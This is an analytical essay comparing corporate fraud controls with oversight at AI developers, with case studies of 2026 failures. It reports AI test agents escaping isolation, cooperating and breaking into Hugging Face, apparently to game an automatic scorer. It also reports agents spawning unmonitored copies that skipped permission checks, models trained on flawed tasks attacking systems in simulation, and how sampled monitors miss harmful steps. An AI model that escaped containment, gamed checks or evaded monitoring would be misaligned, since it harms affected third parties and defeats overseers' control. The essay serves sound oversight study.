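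If three managers each hold a veto, an unsafe run can go ahead only if all three agree to it. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, this cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,500. But all three managers answer to the same chief executive. If the chief executive can replace a manager who refuses, the veto offers little more protection than the refusals at WorldCom, where somebody else made the entry. The automatic pause may be better, because it doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to stop a run.

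### Changing the rules

The people who must follow a safety framework can usually also change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, lets the safety advisers, several department heads and the company's leaders propose changes to it. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which is vaguer than approval, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of the change. Outsiders may therefore not learn of a weaker rule until a month after it takes effect.

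Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

The February rewrite also removed Anthropic's original promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A personal post by an Anthropic employee, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones.

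In a smaller case from 2024, Anthropic used the same power. It finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and Anthropic (2026) gives a sensible reason for the extension, which is that rushing makes tests worse. Still, Anthropic could extend a deadline it had missed, which a warehouse clerk who counted stock late could not do.

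A developer can also reorganise the teams that check its systems. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. The new groups may do the work just as well, but a reviewer should fill in the matrix again after any reorganisation and look for duties that nobody has taken over.

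### When a rival releases first

When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of its framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the industry norm, according to AiNews.

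Anthropic can also argue that a model adds little "marginal" risk because other companies' models already pose much the same danger. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report themselves. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

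Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and one more release would add 0.1 percentage points. The developer can truthfully say that its release changes little. But if ten developers each make this argument and release such a model, the annual risk doubles to 2%.

Anthropic replies that a careful developer who stops alone may make matters worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. That could well be true, but Anthropic also gains from going ahead, so the most valuable part of its rule is the requirement that people who didn't propose the release approve it.

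But Anthropic has also promised that if it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors in developing models that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match them or delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies and will have to use its own judgement.

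### An operator's checks

Operators have fewer checks, and one administrator can often change several of them. Suppose the laptop company uses an AI agent to order goods and pay invoices, and the payables clerk approves anything unusual.

| Check | Who performs it | Who can loosen it | Who would learn of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The payables clerk | The systems administrator, or the clerk, if the software offers to stop asking | Nobody, unless someone reviews the settings |
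| Limits on spending and data | Software | The systems administrator, perhaps on the finance director's orders | Internal audit, if it gets the list of permissions |
| Log of the agent's actions | Software | The systems administrator | Whoever holds a second copy |
| The developer's own monitoring | The AI developer | The AI developer | The AI developer |

A small change to the settings can remove most of a check. Developers' own coding agents usually need a person's approval for any command that doesn't begin with an approved word, according to Carlucci and colleagues. An operator might copy this arrangement and then add "python" to the list of approved words so that the agent can run a monthly report. The agent could then run any Python program without approval.

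Approval prompts also become less effective over time, as pallet counts do. If the agent asks 200 questions a day and each takes 30 seconds to answer properly, the clerk needs an hour and forty minutes a day. A clerk who doesn't have that time will start to approve everything. The operator may therefore do better to drop the prompts for harmless actions and keep them for payments above $1,000, as long as someone other than the clerk approves the new setting.

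### Why testers sometimes remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block dangerous answers. A test that leaves these safeguards on measures them as well as the model's ability. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the 40 it attempts. It scores 30%, but if it would solve the other 60 at the same rate, its real ability is 75%. The developer needs the higher figure because someone who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away.

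OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic also exempts some customers who have good reasons to work without its filters, after vetting each one.

Testers rarely need to switch off every safeguard to measure what a model can do. They have a reason to switch off refusals and filters, which lower the score, but not a monitor that only watches the model. If a task needs a website, they can often put a copy of the site inside the isolated environment instead of connecting the model to the internet. Testers therefore need a separate reason to switch off each safeguard. A model without refusals also needs better containment than usual, as OpenAI learned in July 2026, when models under test broke into another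 company's systems.

When a team needs to test a model with reduced safeguards, someone outside the team should approve the exception, the record should be kept where the testers can't alter it, and a security engineer should be able to refuse the request without losing their job. The permission should also end with the test, so that the unrestricted model doesn't become the version everyone in the organization uses.

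### How far the comparison with fraud goes

Corporate controls and AI oversight are most alike in who holds authority. The people who want to release an AI system usually choose the tests, employ most of the testers and can overrule the advisers, much as WorldCom's finance chief controlled what its auditors saw.

The comparison also holds for incentives. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On $10 million of computing, a team in a hurry could save $2 million by leaving the monitor off. The September guidelines are meant to counter this incentive by making the managers of a training run answerable for its safety case in their performance reviews. No survey like ACFE's counts overrides at AI developers, so a reviewer can use the comparison to decide where to look but not to estimate how often overrides happen.

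Management override requires an improper purpose, and this part of the definition is harder to apply to AI developers because outsiders have rarely shown that a developer had one. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated the model. If so, the control was missing, not overridden. Anthropic published and explained its decision to drop its promise to pause, so that was not override either, although it removed a check that some people had relied on.

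Accountants also have to follow rules that their own company didn't write. Scott Sullivan falsified WorldCom's books because he couldn't change the rule that rent on a used line is an expense. If he could have changed it, he wouldn't have needed to lie, and an auditor looking for false entries would have found none. An AI developer can change its own framework, so a reviewer has to compare each version with the one before as well as look for deception.

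The rules leave more room for judgement than most accounting does. If a model reaches the "critical" level of hacking ability, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached that level. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and continued with smaller ones. It also announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

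Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether "might have reached" counts as reaching and whether the new security measures were the safeguards the rule required, and OpenAI decided both questions. Anthropic has had similar trouble. It wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Decisions like these are judgments, more like a finance director's estimate of unpaid bills than an invoice. A reviewer could therefore test them as auditors test estimates, by checking whether the errors in a developer's past predictions about its models mostly favoured releasing those models sooner.

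The comparison between companies and AI oversight is weakest when an AI model does the checking. Suppose a model reviews an agent's actions and misses 5% of the harmful ones. A second, independent reviewer with the same error rate would cut the misses to 0.25%. But a second copy of the same model has the same weights, so it will tend to make the same mistakes. If it misses 90% of what the first copy missed, 4.5% of the harmful actions still get through.

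Copies of a model may also collude more easily than people do, because two copies might reach the same decision without either risking asking the other. OpenAI takes the possibility seriously enough that its framework lists collusion between a model and the models that oversee it as a subject for research, but that isn't evidence that it happens. A reviewer counting a minimum coalition should treat copies of one model as a single member. Two different models may also share blind spots if their developers trained them on similar data.

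One advantage of AI reviewers is that a developer can test them thousands of times, which would tire or insult human reviewers. The developer could plant 1,000 harmful actions and see which ones each of two reviewers misses. If the first misses 50 and the second catches 45 of those, the second is worth paying for. If the second catches only five, the developer should spend the money on a different model or a person.

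## What recent failures of AI oversight show

The public record of failed checks on AI systems is short, and the companies involved wrote much of it. Five cases include enough detail to ask whether the cause was a missing control, override, collusion, erosion or plain error, and most involve more than one of these.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: three warnings before the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

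| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and getting internet access it shouldn't have |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert shows that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, which OpenAI takes offline |
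| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after two days of fixes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |

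Switching off the safeguards looks like an authorised exception, because the purpose was legitimate and OpenAI routinely tests models this way. But the agents also ran without the automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later tried this reviewer on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The test gave OpenAI no reason to leave out a reviewer that only watches, so this was an absent control. The later trial doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary hacking tests, where much of the permitted activity looks dangerous.

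The advice on 27 June is best described as a simple error. Responders had already traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using a shared service to communicate. They may have expected a hacking test to produce strange traffic, much as staff at Société Générale accepted Kerviel's explanations for strange trades. OpenAI presents the decision as advice from the on-call staff and doesn't mention an order from managers. Stopping the run that day would have given the company two weeks to investigate before the break-in began.

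Restarting on 7 July was a larger mistake, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the agents found another within about a day. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although responders had seen signs of the communication in June. Similarly, NASA's senior managers didn't know about the O-ring waivers before the Challenger launch.

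OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Outsiders haven't established whether haste played a part. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour only for the period from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The advice in June and most of the discussion before the restart fell outside those dates. If a manager had kept the tests running to protect a release date and had hidden the warnings, the failure would count as override rather than error.

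The two accounts also differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers, and broke in mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept those answers. If METR and Redwood are right, the agents were trying to defeat a check on their own work.

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents cooperated during the tests, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Isolation was a control, and the agents defeated it by cooperating. This wasn't collusion in the strict sense, because nobody had assigned them to check one another. A reviewer who had counted each agent as a separate obstacle would have badly overestimated how hard the isolation was to defeat.

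OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an error in the settings had left an outside partner's test environment open to the internet, so the models had no isolation to break through. Anthropic had made the error worse by relying largely on those settings, with no second barrier.

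In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access. Ten of its 122 runs led to unauthorised actions against real targets, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Better isolation would have helped OpenAI, but a test that needs the internet has to rely on a monitor that can stop the run.

### Anthropic: eleven months without filters

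Anthropic uses filters to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 contractors had roughly 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026.

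By COSO's test, the filters were never "present" on these platforms, although they worked elsewhere. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking by mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also treats this as a mistake, but he is more troubled by how long such mistakes last than by the mistake itself.

The same setting also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic nominally had a preventive control and a detective one, but a single setting disabled both, so a reviewer should have counted them as one. The remaining protection was the vetting of contractors by outside vendors. Anthropic says many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about.

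Anthropic later had a Claude model read every message people had sent on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

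The small sample of red-teaming conversations, 30 of 378, is the weak point in the evidence. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, where that person's dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work. If eight of the 378 conversations had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 51% chance of missing all eight. Anthropic has other reasons to think little harm resulted, including that most of the conversations were short. Still, reading the other 348 would have strengthened the evidence with little effort.

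### Correcting the February report

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. In it, Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Reviewers make this kind of omission when they start from the existing checks instead of a list of what needs protecting. In August, Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", a correction that appears in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

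Anthropic also raised its current rating for misalignment, meaning harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It gave a different reason for this change, citing recent incidents in hacking tests, but added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to a review of the draft written by one of Anthropic's models at the company's request. Mowshowitz finds the arguments for "very low" unconvincing and leans towards "medium".

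The February rating was a plain error, and publishing the correction counts in Anthropic's favour. Toshiba and WorldCom corrected their accounts only after investigators or auditors had found the false figures. But the error made Anthropic's models look safer than they were, and reviewers should watch for errors in that direction when they check a developer's estimates. One correction isn't enough to show bias. More usefully, Anthropic itself concludes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

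### An employee outside the logs

Anthropic's August report also covers unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers that held very sensitive material. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic wasn't monitoring those either. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

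Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. Without that record, the agents ran unseen, and no one has the evidence needed to classify what they did.

This employee's use was not logged, so a control was absent, and the outdated instructions suggest that controls had also eroded somewhat. It isn't clear why the logs excluded this use. If a manager had approved the gap for a good reason and someone independent had reviewed it, it was an authorised exception that went wrong. If the employee had arranged it to avoid scrutiny, it was closer to override. Nobody has suggested that the employee did this, but a reviewer should ask who granted the exemption and when it was due to end.

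Even where Anthropic monitored its staff's agents, it often checked only a sample. It checked 25% of potentially consequential actions in its most common coding tools, and 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model used tools. If an agent takes ten harmful steps and the monitor samples each step independently, it has a 94% chance of seeing at least one at the 25% rate, but only about a 2% chance at the 0.2% rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the hacking incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

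By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

### How often people let agents act without approval

The unlogged agents skipped permission checks because of old instructions, but many users turn such checks off deliberately. According to figures Anthropic published in 2026, new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking in about 20% of their sessions. People who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40% of theirs. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users agreed 93% of the time.

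These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% of the requests, but so does a user who refuses 70 at random and lets through about 65 harmful ones. To tell these users apart, an operator has to plant some harmful requests and see who refuses them.

The rise with experience has several possible causes. People who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so experienced users may have trusted it more from the start. They also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some have probably stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. In the terms used for the laptop purchase, they have replaced a preventive control with a detective one,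 which is reasonable for editing a draft but not for deleting the only copy of a file.

Anthropic's engineers say that better training and safeguards have made agent failures less likely, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. They therefore favour limiting what an agent can reach. An operator who does this can more safely drop most approval prompts. That is better than keeping prompts that staff approve without reading, because the settings would still show the check as on even though nobody was reviewing the requests.

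### Reviews and tests that ran out of time

The clearest case of erosion comes from Anthropic's own account of how it trains models. If a reinforcement learning task contains a loophole, the model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person then decides whether each flag is right.

By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than its reviewers could vet them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

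In April Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs. The people who set the pace slowed down once they saw it was weakening the review, which is a good reason to call the failure erosion rather than override.

Anthropic then tested how much the check mattered by training a model on 80 tasks with known or suspected loopholes. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause serious misbehaviour, but not that they caused the summer's incidents, because flawed tasks were much more concentrated in this training than they are when only a few slip through.

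News reports have described time pressure on the tests OpenAI runs before releasing a model. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that some staff felt pressed to hurry. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had only days, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

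Both sides could be right about the facts. Software can now run tests in an afternoon that once took a team a month, so a shorter testing period isn't always worse. But testers find some problems only after weeks of using a model, and one told the Financial Times that this had happened with GPT-4, two months into testing.

As with the warehouse manager who halved the stock counts, this could be erosion, an authorised exception or override, depending on what OpenAI's leaders knew and how open they were about it. The two newspapers' reports support the claim that OpenAI rushed, but they don't establish that its leaders concealed anything.

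More recent reports point the other way for public releases. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing Astra's release and pausing some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Some of the pressure may have moved to models that developers use internally. Mowshowitz reports that before Anthropic gave its staff the unreleased Model 2, it held a much shorter review than it would for a public release. The review was mostly discussions among senior people and drew mainly on tests of earlier versions. Anthropic did start with a limited group in better-controlled settings, which partly compensates for this.

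### Microsoft's trial in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve new uses of OpenAI's most capable models. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, has described how Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account to The New York Times in 2024.

A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the trial had used any of OpenAI's models. After the newspaper's article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that small trials of its Bing search engine had included an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

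This is the closest of the five cases to management override. Microsoft needed the board's approval and went ahead without it. Microsoft ran the product and could launch it without the board's agreement, so the minimum coalition was one company. However, evidence of an improper purpose is missing. The people who started the trial may have believed that a small experiment didn't need approval, either because the rule was unclear or because they misread it. Microsoft's mistaken denial fits both an honest misunderstanding and a deliberate evasion, because a press office may not hear about either.

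A reviewer could check whether Microsoft had sought approval for earlier trials of the same size, since that would show its staff knew the rule.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or to speaking out.

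The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

If OpenAI's account is right, the company enforced a legitimate control. A developer has good reasons to limit who can share sensitive information, and exempting safety staff would weaken that limit. If the researchers' account is right, managers punished people for helping an outsider check the company, which would be close to override. The three researchers may also have broken a rule that obstructed the outside check, either as written or as OpenAI applied it.

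The public facts don't show which of these accounts is right. An independent reviewer would need to see what the researchers shared, what the policy and their instructions allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same thing.

### The tally

None of the five cases is an established example of people colluding or overriding a control. Microsoft's trial probably bypassed a control, but no motive has been proven. OpenAI's shortened tests and its dismissals might involve override, depending on facts still in dispute. The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's Risk Report mostly concern gaps and mistakes.

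Only the gaps at Anthropic went unnoticed until something exposed them. At OpenAI, a team saw the warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, and responders saw them two more times.

| Failure | Best classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no automatic reviewer on the test agents | Absent control | Evidence that someone removed it to save time or money |
| OpenAI: the run continued on 27 June, and tests restarted on 7 July | Plain error | Evidence of pressure to keep testing and of hidden warnings |
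| OpenAI: isolated agents cooperated | Similar to collusion, among AI agents | A stricter or looser definition of the term |
| Anthropic: a test environment open to the internet | Plain error | Earlier warnings that somebody ignored |
| Anthropic: contractor platforms without filters | Absent control | Evidence that somebody knew |
| Anthropic: an employee's unlogged agents | Absent control | The reason for the missing logs |
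| Anthropic: February rating too low | Plain error | Evidence that the writers knew about the gap |
| Anthropic: correct flags dismissed | Erosion | Evidence that managers knew and hid it |
| OpenAI: shortened release tests | Disputed: erosion, exception or override | What leaders knew and recorded |
| Microsoft: trial without approval | Disputed: override or error | Whether staff knew they needed approval |
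| OpenAI: dismissal of three researchers | Disputed: enforcement or override | What the researchers shared and what the rules allowed |

Of the eleven separate failures, three were absent controls, three were plain errors, one was a case of erosion, one resembled collusion among AI agents, and three were disputes. This order is roughly what a reviewer would expect from the fraud survey, in which examiners also blamed missing controls and reviews far more often than override.

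The count probably understates override because the companies themselves disclosed all eight undisputed failures, and a company can admit to a wrong setting much more easily than to a manager who ignored the rules. In all three disputes, the suspicion of override came from current or former insiders. A reviewer who reads only what developers publish will therefore find mostly gaps and errors, however common override is.

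## Checks that those in charge cannot remove alone

An outside evaluator could find failures that a developer doesn't disclose, but it offers little protection against override if the developer's managers can dismiss it. Listed companies once had this problem with their auditors, and the US Congress tried to solve it in 2002.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Before it, senior managers often chose the outside auditor in practice and could replace one who asked awkward questions. The Act gives that power to the audit committee, which must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. Every committee member must be independent of management, the company must fund the committee's work, and staff must have a confidential way to send it complaints about the accounts.

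Section 404 of the Act also requires managers to assess every year the company's controls over financial reporting. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor then publishes an opinion on those controls. A finance director who wants a more compliant auditor now has to win over the committee, which raises the number of people needed from one to several.

At first, section 404 applied only to companies with at least $75 million of publicly traded shares. The best evidence on its effects comes from comparing companies just above that line with those just below it, which show roughly what would have happened without the rule. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, found that audit fees roughly doubled for companies just above the line. Their managers reported more cautious earnings, which probably means less exaggeration, but on balance compliance lowered these companies' market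 value. The comparison covers small companies in the first years of the rule, when compliance cost the most.

Costs later fell for companies that needed the auditor's opinion, from an average of $2.87 million a year before regulators simplified the rules in 2007 to $2.33 million afterwards, according to a 2009 SEC study. If section 404 lowered the share of large companies that commit securities fraud each year from Dyck and colleagues' estimate of 10% to 9%, it would pay for itself wherever a fraud costs more than $233 million. Shareholders in a large company can easily lose that much, but those in a company worth $75 million can't.

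Exempting small companies has a cost too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* that companies excused from the auditor's opinion saved $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. The earnings figure is much less certain than the fee figure because it depends on an estimate of how many weaknesses an auditor would have found.

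The opinions miss many control weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, looked at companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved. But they found only weak evidence that the Act was the cause, and considered its net benefit unsettled.

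### Fraudulent companies had ordinary boards

An independent board is supposed to make these checks work, but it is hard to judge a board by its membership. In their 2010 study for COSO, Beasley and colleagues compared companies accused of fraud with similar companies that weren't. The boards differed little, and some of the differences were the opposite of what one would expect.

Beasley's 1996 study found that companies without fraud had a larger share of outside directors than companies with fraud. The difference may have shrunk by the 2010 study because most listed companies had adopted the same board structure by then. The 2010 finding shows that a reviewer learns little from counting independent directors. It doesn't show that the Act failed, since most of the frauds in that study began before the Act took effect.

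A change of auditor was a better warning sign. Among the companies accused of fraud, 26% changed auditors between their last honest accounts and their last false ones, compared with 12% of the other companies over the same period. Some of those auditors may have resigned rather than been dismissed, but either way the company lost the auditors who knew its books best.

A reviewer can therefore ask four questions about any checker. Who appoints it, who pays it, who informs it, and who can dismiss it?

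| Checker | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | Who informs it? | Who can dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor of a listed company | The audit committee | The company, on terms the committee sets | Managers, plus banks and customers | The audit committee |
| Internal audit at an AI developer | The board, if the developer follows normal practice | The developer | Staff, records and systems | The board |
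| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | A large majority of shareholders can change its powers |
| METR, working inside a developer | The developer invites it | Mostly donors, though developers give free computing credits | The developer | The developer, by ending its access |

The answers about information are consistently the weakest. An auditor can confirm a company's balance by writing to its bank, but no outsider holds a second copy of an AI developer's logs.

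### Internal audit for AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the boards of AI developers need their own source of information. Outside directors work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how dangerous a model is, while a head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Public information at the time suggested that no leading developer had an internal audit function.

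Internal auditors could sit in on the meetings where researchers interpret a worrying test result, and challenge any attempt to explain it away. They could also take complaints from whistleblowers. Because the auditors work for the company, an employee could show them secrets that would be dangerous to publish.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out what such auditors might examine.

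| Subject of the audit | Example | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the filters block dangerous answers? | Quickly, as people find new ways round them | High |
| The systems around the model | Do the logs cover every agent? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can anyone veto a release? | Slowest | Low |

An audit that examines only governance can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 when hackers broke in through a known weakness that staff hadn't fixed.

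Judging by recent failures, a developer that can afford only one kind of audit should probably begin with the systems around its models. The filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms, the test environment open to the internet and the unlogged agents were all faults in such systems. An auditor could have found the missing filters by comparing a list of every platform where people talk to Anthropic's models with a list of those where the filters ran.

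Companies usually audit high-risk areas about once a year. If faults appear at random times and every audit finds them, a fault lasts six months on average with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly ones. Quarterly audits take roughly four times as much time, though, and few companies in any industry do them. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks. The break-in at Hugging Face began about six and a half weeks after a team at OpenAI first saw agents exchanging messages, so a rapid review that started that day might still have ended too late. Software that audits continuously would be faster, though someone would have to audit it too.

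The auditors' access determines what they can conclude. They can judge from policies and procedures whether a check is well designed, but they need interviews, incident records and often logs or the model itself to learn whether it works. Access can be partial, as when OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, limited and temporary access to the private reasoning of two of its models. If a developer refuses even this, Gomez and colleagues think the auditors should say openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

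The last choice is whether to employ staff auditors or an outside firm. Staff auditors know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may suspect them of judging their own employer too leniently. An outside firm looks more independent, though it knows the systems less well and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in specialists as needed. A young developer can start internal audits before it is able to build its own department. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

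Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors. WorldCom's internal auditors exposed the company's fraud partly because they defied the finance chief they reported to. Direct access to the board would make such defiance less necessary, unless the chief executive also controls the board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to make its board harder for managers and investors to control. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain that the Trust gradually gains the power to elect a majority of the directors. The three are a law professor and two lawyers who advised Anthropic on the Trust, so their account is informed but friendly.

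The power to choose directors is much stronger than the power to give advice, because directors can replace a chief executive. However, under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. This would take far more people than one executive, but they would all have money at stake in Anthropic's growth.

The Trust can also require an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Otherwise, Anthropic must get a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. GovAI calls this threshold "a very high bar", but the Trust can require a review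 long before a model reaches it.

The terms for reviewers are fairly good. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic, except confidential details. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The trustees must approve the choice of reviewer, so executives can't pick a friendly one on their own.

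Without a review, the trustees depend on briefings from Anthropic, so ordering one is probably their best way to find out what those briefings omit. But the review may be private, and outsiders might then never learn that the Trust had asked for it. The board can also remove the trustees' right to order a review, because it can amend the policy without their agreement. That is less of a worry once the Trust has elected most of the board.

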